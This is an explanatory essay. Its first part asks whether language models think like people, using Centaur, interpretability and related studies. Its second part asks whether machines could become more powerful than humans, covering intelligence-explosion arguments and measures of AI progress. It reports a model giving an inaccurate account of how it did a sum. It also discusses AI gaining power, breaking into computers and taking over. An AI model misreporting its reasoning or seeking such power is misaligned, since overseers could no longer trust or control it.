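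People who call a machine "human-like" may mean that it gives the answers people give, makes the mistakes people make, learns as people learn, or reaches its answers by the same process. Each claim can be true when the others are false, so researchers have to test them separately. But a result about one can be evidence about another. If a program and a child both answer 45 to 52 − 17, their shared mistake is stronger evidence about the program's method than a shared correct answer would be, because very few methods of subtraction give 45, while many give the correct answer, 35.

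### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the steps. One of his examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices because a shopkeeper needs the total. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry. At the implementation level, it might use metal wheels or electronic circuits.

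Two systems that always give the same answers match at the computational level, but may not match at any other level. A machine that uses the same process as people also matches them at the algorithmic level. Shared errors and a shared course of learning are both evidence of an algorithmic match, although two systems can arrive at the same method by different routes.

Hardly anyone who calls a machine human-like means that it matches people at every level. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, recall a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. A useful model leaves things out, so anyone who says that a machine is or isn't human-like has to say which level they mean and how closely the machine's steps have to match a person's.

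### What a horse, a dog and a noisy party can teach

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. Hans had a remarkable ability to notice the tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps, and he relied on these instead of arithmetic.

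Machines can use similar shortcuts. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) describes an image classifier that labelled a picture of the Alps as a dog after researchers made changes too small for people to see. The classifier had been accurate on ordinary pictures, but it evidently relied on different features from those people use. To find out whether a system relies on a shortcut, testers need problems on which the shortcut fails, like Pfungst's questions.

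In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had watched his dog learn, by accident and repetition, to lift the latch of a gate with its head. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches.

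The canon is harder to apply to an LLM. Following a cue is plausibly simpler for a horse than doing arithmetic, but it isn't obvious whether a network with billions of adjustable numbers can store thousands of sums more simply than a method of addition. The canon also helps only when both explanations fit the evidence, so an experiment that separates them is better. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses an article by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue that the evidence that image-recognition networks work as people do is remarkably weak because researchers have not tested the idea severely. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. A problem where the child would wrongly get 45 is a severe test of whether the subtraction program uses her method, but 58 − 17 is not, because her method gives the right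 answer there.

The opposite mistake is to underrate a machine. In his work on language, Chomsky distinguished competence (what a system knows or can do) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Someone who speaks good French may still misunderstand half of what people say at a noisy party. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines and argued that comparing them with people is fair only if both face similar limits, or if each gets a version of the task that suits it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when the harness stopped erasing its reasoning, so the lower score was a poor guide to its competence.

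*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, describes two ways of judging machines unfairly by human standards. One is to overlook that a machine may have failed because of something incidental to the ability, such as the wording of the question. An LLM may answer badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, yet reliably give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The other is to deny that a machine has an ability just because it does the task differently from humans. This second warning is about whether a machine has an ability, not whether it is human-like. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply without doing it the way people do.

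People can also be worse at a task than researchers assume. The Animal-AI study mentions that children can't reliably bend a wire into a hook without being shown until they are about 8 to 10, and that adults sometimes avoid a trap that couldn't work. In the study's own experiment, 52 children aged 6 to 10 and 30 AI agents looked for food in the same virtual arena, in tasks adapted from research on animals. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were much better at making detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. Both did badly when they had to use tools, so an agent's failure there was no sign that it was unlike a child. Without the children's scores, researchers couldn't have known which of the agents' failures mattered. The agents came from a 2019 competition, so the results don't show how today's systems would perform.

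### Predicting what people choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, introduced Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to build a machine that responds as people do. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text to create a dataset called Psych-101. The text might describe, for example, a participant who saw two slot machines, pressed the key for the left one and won 50 points.

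Binz and colleagues then took Llama 3.1, an LLM from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original. They trained only the new numbers, and only to improve the model's predictions of people's choices, not of the instructions or the results. They kept back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing.

They measured how much probability the model gave to the choice each person made. The penalty for a choice given probability p was −ln(p), so a probability of 80% gives a penalty of 0.22 and a probability of 20% gives 1.61. The table shows the average penalties, where lower is better. The specialized models are theories that psychologists had already developed for particular kinds of task.

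| Test | Centaur | Llama without the new training | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialized models. Centaur predicted choices better than those models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The new story used magic carpets instead of spaceships looking for treasure on distant planets. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it, although nobody had trained the model on response times.

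In another study, people had tried to predict the moves of human players and of an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves but only 35% of the artificial player's, a pattern similar to that of the people in the study. So Centaur had learned something about how people play, not just how to predict any sequence of moves.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person from start to finish. Suppose someone chooses the left slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right one 45 times. A rule that predicts the person will repeat their previous choice is correct for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule made the choices itself, starting with the left machine, it would never switch to the right one.

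*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a task with two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner well, but when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly and in some runs never switched machines. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted less well but played more like the learner. Because the learner was a simulation using the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the result is only indirect evidence about people.

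Namazova and colleagues used real human data for a second task, in which people get either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People with six choices explore more at first, because they can use what they learn in later choices. When Centaur played the task itself, it didn't show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that on the same task Centaur scored about as well as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Different patterns of choice can produce similar scores, but the two findings about exploration seem to conflict. Someone would have to apply both analyses to the same simulated choices to find out why.

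### Does Centaur read the question?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked for a Clever Hans effect in the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks with no instructions or misleading ones, and on two when given only past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

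Their results show that much of Centaur's success doesn't depend on the instructions. But the misleading order is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur predicts what a participant will do next, and the participant in the text had been told to press J and kept pressing other keys. A psychologist who read that transcript would also expect the participant to keep ignoring the order. Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it made some use of the instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks don't refute the broader programme but are enough to "shift the burden of proof".

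In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026), Oh and Gobet ran a larger test, training fourteen smaller models on the same data. Besides deleting text, they replaced its details while keeping its layout, so the text still showed that something had appeared and that a result had followed, but not what either was. This removed about three-quarters of what the models had gained from training and left them worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain how well these models do. Changing the order of the trials made no difference in a task where each trial was independent, but it did in a task where earlier answers determined what came next, as we should expect if the models use the structure of the task.

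Oh and Gobet's other findings make Centaur's success less impressive. With enough added parameters to train, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as their own reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 experiments from outside the training collection, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training. The evidence indicates that machines can answer as humans do one choice at a time in familiar kinds of experiment, but only partly in unfamiliar experiments or over whole sequences of choices.

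*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that Centaur reads a description of each experiment, while many of the people saw pictures and had to respond within a time limit. In all of this evidence, nobody had given people the written version that Centaur gets. If people chose differently when they read about a flashing light than when they saw one, Centaur's answers would match how people respond to the light, not how they respond to the description.

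### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of human thinking. Bowers and colleagues reply, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it. In Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock and people to an analogue one. The two clocks can show the same time, but opening the digital one would teach nobody about the cogs and springs in the other.

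Orr and colleagues make the objection more precise. A theory of memory should rule some results out, and no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or to recall older memories more easily than recent ones. But a model like Centaur could learn to reproduce those patterns just as well if they were in its training data. We therefore learn little about why people show the real patterns from the model's ability to reproduce them.

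This is right about Centaur alone, but a good predictor can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule explained the choices better than earlier theories, though not as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert rated it good. The researchers replaced the rule with a simple formula that combined the number of good ratings with the experts' reliability in every choice, not only in ties, and it fitted the data as well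 as Centaur did.

The formula describes what people weigh up, and anyone can test it on new products. Centaur showed that the unexplained choices were not random. Oh and Gobet recommend using models like Centaur in this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and say that the models "are not theories of cognition".

### The same mistakes, and the same reasons

A machine that matched people's abilities would also have to share their limits. Kritik Bakis reports that Bowers and his colleagues got Centaur to recall up to 256 digits, when people can usually manage about seven. It also reports that they got Centaur to respond in a supposed reaction time of one millisecond, which is too short for a signal to travel from a person's eye to their finger. The digit result is a poor measure of Centaur's memory because an LLM can look back at the digits, but it is good evidence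 that Centaur had not learned a limit that affects almost everything people do.

Namazova and colleagues also gave Centaur the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in its training. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule for too long, and sometimes abandon the new one after they have found it. Centaur made both mistakes considerably more often than people do.

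Other machine errors are much more like human ones. People are more likely to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds better than "All flowers need water, and dogs need water, so dogs are flowers", although both have the same faulty form. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLMs make this mistake too, in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. Their models had learned from human writing, so they could have picked up the bias from people's bad arguments or developed it because believable conclusions are usually true. Only the second explanation would resemble how people are thought to acquire the bias.

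Two judges may also agree for different reasons. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, asked three LLMs to rate 2,302 news websites as reliable or unreliable from their homepage text. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by fixed criteria. The LLMs agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, depending on the model. They were less accurate about reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rated a third of them unreliable. All three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

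Some of this disagreement was to be expected, because NewsGuard's staff consider things a homepage may not reveal, such as whether a site corrects its mistakes. A person who saw only the homepage might have made the same errors. A later version of the research, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, therefore gave people and models the same conditions. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, one of whom worked on it, the models often reached the same verdicts as people but by different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence, and mentioned missing corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models' answers stayed confident even when the text said that the evidence was uncertain.

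The difference in criteria is harder to establish than the difference in confidence. Loru and colleagues asked each model for key words that explained its rating, and got terms such as "neutral language" for reliable sites and "sensationalism" for unreliable ones. But a model can give a sensible list of reasons without having used them, and so can a person. A better test would change one thing at a time, for instance by rewriting a sensational headline in neutral words without changing the facts, and compare how the ratings from models and people changed. The experiments also used models from 2024, and a newer model might be more cautious. On present evidence, machines share some human errors but not others, and a machine and a person can give the same rating for different reasons.

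### How much language a child needs

LLMs learn from far more language than children do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more words than a child encounters. Its organizers allow 100 million words in one category and 10 million in another, and test the models on grammar, answering questions and other skills. The winner of the 2024 competition, which had 31 entries, combined two kinds of training: predicting the next word and filling in missing words. The results show that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from a child-sized amount of text. But entries that used more computation generally did better, because the rules allowed a model to go over the same text many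 times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

The organizers also had a category for models that learned from pictures as well as text, but no entry beat the models supplied for comparison. This category matters because children learn from more than the hundred million words they hear. A child hears "cup" while she is holding one, and someone responds when she asks for it. Counting only words makes children look more efficient than they are, though nobody knows by how much. As Chomsky emphasized, evolution also gave children innate equipment that an untrained network lacks.

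Children and language models also learn words in a different order. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared when children and several small language models learned more than 600 common words. How often a word occurred had far more effect on when the models learned it than on when children did. Children tend to be early to learn words for things they can see and touch, even when they hear other words more often, but the models showed no such tendency. Both children and models were slower to learn words that appeared in long sentences.

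The difference between machines and people is even greater after training. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur, once trained, doesn't change from one participant to the next, whereas a person who has taken part in one experiment comes to the second with some experience. The evidence mostly suggests that machines don't learn as people do. Models can learn grammar from as few words as children do, but so far they do it by going over the text repeatedly, and they learn words in a different order.

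### Looking at the process

Behaviour can sometimes reveal a process fairly precisely. In the task with spaceships, each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other one. When a player finds treasure after one of these rare trips, a player who simply repeats what worked will take the same ship again, while one who has understood the routes will take the other ship, which is more likely to go back to that planet. Some people use the first strategy, some use the second, and many mix the two. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its simulated participants varied in the same way.

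They also tried to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people who had done this task in a scanner, using the numbers inside Centaur. Centaur's numbers gave better predictions than Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data.

Da Pelo and colleagues tested how much this proves. They gave other LLMs information about how the task works but no training on human choices. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, and models without Centaur's training also matched the brain data closely. So neither kind of match shows that Centaur has acquired a specifically human process. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of attributing human-level behaviour to human mechanisms.

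Very different systems can match the same brain data. For example, if a lamp lit up whenever a participant found treasure, its brightness would predict activity in parts of the brain that respond to reward, because both depend on the same event. Any system that tracks what happens in the task will match the brain data to some extent, whatever it does with the information.

Researchers can look inside an LLM, change one part and see what happens, which they can rarely do with people. This work is called interpretability. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did it with the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one set of its internal features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the school textbook method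 of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the method the researchers had found. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence of its process, which is one more reason to be careful with the key words that Loru and colleagues collected.

In another case the model looked more human. It had to write a second line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the line, and the line it then wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit". So the model had picked a rhyme in advance and built the line towards it, as many poets do. This is better evidence than a correlation with brain scans, because changing the supposed plan changed the result.

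Whether these two cases count as human-like depends on how much detail we use to describe the steps. "Choose a rhyme, then write towards it" fits both the model and a poet. A more detailed description of what information each uses, and in what order, might fit only one of them. Lindsey and colleagues say their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the clear cases may not be typical.

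In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure in language models that resembles the workspace in global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialized processes in the brain run unconsciously at the same time. Information competes to enter a shared workspace, which holds a small amount at a time and makes it available to all these processes. That is why someone who notices a smell of burning can talk about it, remember it and get up to check the oven.

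A similar structure in an LLM would be a likeness at the algorithmic level, though how close a likeness would depend on how much of the theory it matched. In the usual LLM design, each layer adds its results to a common stream that every later layer can read, so some sharing of information is built in and finding it would not be a severe test. Limited capacity and competition for it are less expected, so finding them would be better evidence. Researchers could look for them by giving a model more and more things to track and checking whether one item pushes out another, as happens in people. They could also replace one item in the shared structure and check whether the model's speech, plans and inferences all changed together.

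Baars meant his workspace theory to explain consciousness, but other researchers reject it, and some think that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain. If they are right, a machine could have a complete workspace and no experience. A shared workspace also wouldn't show that the processes around it were alike. The evidence so far shows only a partial match between the processes in LLMs and people. Some of the steps in some tasks match when we describe them broadly, others clearly don't, and for most of what an LLM does, nobody has yet identified the steps in either the model or people.

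## Whether machines could become more powerful than humans

Machines could come to control events even if their internal processes were nothing like ours. Whether they could depends partly on their capability (what they can do) and partly on their power (what they can bring about given their resources, their access and the opposition they face).

Suppose a company runs three copies of the same LLM. The first can only answer one employee's questions. The second has a bank account, an email address and permission to hire people. The third has these too, but a rival firm uses an equally good model to outbid it on every deal. The three copies have the same capability, but the second has the most power. A system can also have a lot of power and hardly any capability. For example, a program that can flood a valley by opening the gates of a dam may be only a few lines long.

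### More powerful than whom?

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In his view, the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

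Good compares the machine with any single person, and Bostrom compares superintelligence with human performance in nearly all domains of interest. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher standard, describing an intelligence explosion as leading to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". A machine could outdo every individual scientist and still discover less in a year than all of them together. All three standards concern capability, and a machine that met any of them would still have very little power if it were kept in a locked room with no outside connection.

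The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risks of advanced AI. In its *What is Intelligence?*, Luke Muehlhauser suggests defining intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. He starts from Legg and Hutter's idea of success in many environments, which he calls optimization power because it measures how well an agent can shape the world to suit its preferences. He divides by resources because, if two agents have the same optimization power but one needs far more resources, he thinks the other is more intelligent.

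The ratio of results to resources used is a poor guide to who would win a conflict. Suppose a person achieves 1 unit of whatever they want with 1 unit of resources, while a machine achieves 100 units with 1,000. The person scores 1 and the machine scores 0.1, but the machine has a hundred times the effect. Efficiency still affects power indirectly, because an owner with a fixed number of chips can run ten times as many copies of a system if each copy needs a tenth as many chips.

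Muehlhauser doesn't think anyone has to settle the definition of intelligence first. In 1995 a car drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. People could disagree about whether it was a "self-driving car", but engineers could still measure how often such cars crashed or got stuck and keep improving them.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful version of Good's argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

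1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a legal ban.

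Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, which lets him set aside Block's and Searle's objections. A machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

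The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that doing it better doesn't produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't make it cleverer either. With machine learning, however, engineers can usually improve the method or run it for longer.

The third premise needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as people. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine ever gets more than about 21% ahead of people.

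Speed could make up for some of this. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found MIRI, imagined AIs designing computer chips. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of work, as the designers experience time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and the total never reaches four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this process at some point, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the limit.

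### The same argument without the word "intelligence"

Chalmers also restates the argument for people who think there is no such thing as general intelligence, replacing it with two capacities, G and H. G has to be self-amplifying, meaning we can build systems with more G than we have, and each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. H is a capacity we care about, and enough G must eventually produce any given level of H. If both conditions hold, G and H will both explode unless something prevents it.

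For example, G could be programming ability and H a kind of scientific reasoning. We can ask whether programs can write programs that are better at programming without deciding whether a good programmer is intelligent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) therefore calls the dispute over whether a general capacity called "intelligence" exists a red herring.

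That is right about the word, but whether any capacity amplifies itself for long enough to matter, and what it correlates with, are still questions of fact. Chalmers calls the correlated capacity H, and his examples include doing science, creating weapons, being happy and taking over the world. Taking over the world depends on how everyone else responds, so it is a form of power as much as a capacity of the machine. A hundredfold increase in programming ability might let a system break into most of today's computers, but not if the defenders' systems had improved just as much.

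A critic published by IEET complains that the condition "absent defeaters" makes Chalmers's argument empty, since anything that went wrong would count as a defeater. This isn't quite fair to the published version, which would be wrong if machines used their abilities fully and each generation still improved less than the last. But because of the condition, the argument gives no probability that superintelligence will arrive. Chalmers himself thinks that people or machines may well choose not to build it.

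### Does intelligence depend on its situation?

Chollet rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that intelligence is "situational" and that at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". Chollet argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't develop human abilities. He concludes that most of our intelligence lies in our civilization rather than in our heads, and that a better brain alone would achieve little. In an AI Podcast interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he adds that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

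Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that every mind needs a suitable environment, but says people can cope with a very wide range of them. They have walked on the Moon, which an octopus can't do. People at a console could also learn to control a robot octopus, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. As for culture, human Go players spent centuries building their knowledge of the game, yet the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

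AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But Go is an unusually convenient case, because a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. A machine could not find out in three days whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, unless it could predict the result from what people already know. So Chollet is probably right that the environment would slow a machine down at many tasks, but that doesn't make an intelligence explosion impossible. A computer can quickly test the programs it writes, and a machine with access to the internet starts with much of our civilization's knowledge.

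### Diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes how fast and how long Chalmers and Bostrom expect machine intelligence to grow. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points out that a 1960 model of world population, fitted to equally impressive growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

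His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't bring back the easy discoveries.

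Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes almost instant and the rest stays the same, the whole computation runs only about ten times as fast.

Thorstad also says that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Across chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. But whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means a player should score about ten times as many points as the opponent. If a program rises from 400 points behind a grandmaster to level, and then to 400 ahead, its rating grows linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to the grandmaster's grows exponentially, from about 1:10 to 1:1 to 10:1. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument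 works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. It is therefore better to ask how soon machines could do particular things, such as design a working vaccine, than whether their intelligence is growing exponentially.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with a single example. He says Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing helped design a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference in ability was small, or that Turing's computers could design anything. Today's LLMs clearly can, so that last objection doesn't apply to them, but one example still can't show that improvements continue for dozens of generations.

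Thorstad's reasons make endless acceleration unlikely. We can learn much less from them about whether machines will overtake people, because growth that eventually levels off may do so far above the human level. We also can't tell from them when returns will fall far enough to stop an explosion, since that requires measuring the returns.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

In an essay summarized by The New Atlantis, Kevin Kelly claims that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and that any single number used to represent this combination would be arbitrary.

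Machines could gain control of events without being ahead of us on a scale of intelligence, if they were good enough at the things that mattered. One army can defeat another even though no single number measures an army's strength, just as none measures intelligence. How much soldiers, supplies, weapons and morale each count depends on the war.

An uneven set of abilities makes the outcome harder to predict. A system might write excellent software but fail to detect an obvious lie, and its opponents would try to exploit that weakness. Anyone who forecasts that machines will overpower people therefore has to say which abilities the machines would need and whether their weaknesses would hinder them.

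### Time horizons and the Epoch index

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023.

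The most recent values are much less certain. METR's chart gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't measure reliably above that level, so they can't reliably show which of two models above it is more capable. The values also depend on the choice of statistical model. In March, METR made a correction that reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

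Suppose a model's true horizon is 16 hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 3.3 doublings. METR's January figures, from before the correction, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which implies about ten months. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was about 196 days, which implies 21 months. Both forecasts assume that the trend continues.

A horizon is also a poor measure of reliability over a series of tasks. If a plan depends on ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts unless the model can notice and repair its mistakes.

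The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it doesn't depend on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress had sped up earlier in 2024, but the trend since then is close to a straight line. This would be evidence against an intelligence explosion so far if a point meant the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, but, as Lewis pointed out, nobody has shown that it does.

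Companies were also spending far more each year to keep the trend steady. The number of staff at leading AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips was growing about threefold. A trend that held steady while spending rose this fast doesn't show what would happen if spending levelled off, or if machines started to do much more of the research.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

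Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. By this they mean that AI systems could keep it going without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow once machines can design machines, as Good assumed it would, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve.

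In the main feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if a small improvement in algorithms eventually causes a larger one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first step from the Epoch index, on which a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. For the third step, they assume that 1% more research effort eventually improves algorithms by 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year. The remaining step, the second, is how much research effort one extra index point adds, and its break-even value is 1 / 0.065, or about 15%.

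The estimate of the real value starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. AI had no clear benefit for engineers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. The best Claude model in the comparison, Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher on the index than 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

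| Extra research effort per index point | First improvement | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 0.59% | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

At 9% the effect dies away, while at 20%, a value chosen for illustration, it keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining. They also think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that an engineer's productivity overstates the gain in research, which also needs chips for experiments. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

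The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The overall average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be about 18% per point, above the 15% threshold. The threshold itself is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite another estimate of ten times. If that estimate is used and the other assumptions are unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

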